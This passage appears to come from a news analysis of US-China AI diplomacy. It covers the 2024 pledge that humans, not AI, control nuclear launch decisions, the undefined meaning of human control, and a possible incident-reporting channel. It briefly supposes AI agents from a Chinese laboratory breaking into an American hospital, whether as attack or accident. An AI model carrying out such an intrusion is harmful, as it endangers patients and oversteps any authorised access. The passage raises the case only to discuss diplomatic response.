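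Presidents Biden and Xi were more precise in November 2024, when both governments put in writing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not a treaty either, but each side could quote the other's words. The public accounts of the 2026 talks mention no limit on training, no shared safety test and no inspections, and they don't define human control. Without a definition, it is unclear whether an officer has control if he approves a list of 100 targets in a minute, which is too little time to check many of them.

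The incident channel could be the most useful result. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital, officials could ask Beijing whether it was an attack or an accident before deciding how to respond. But nothing made public obliges either government to report an incident or answer the other's questions. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
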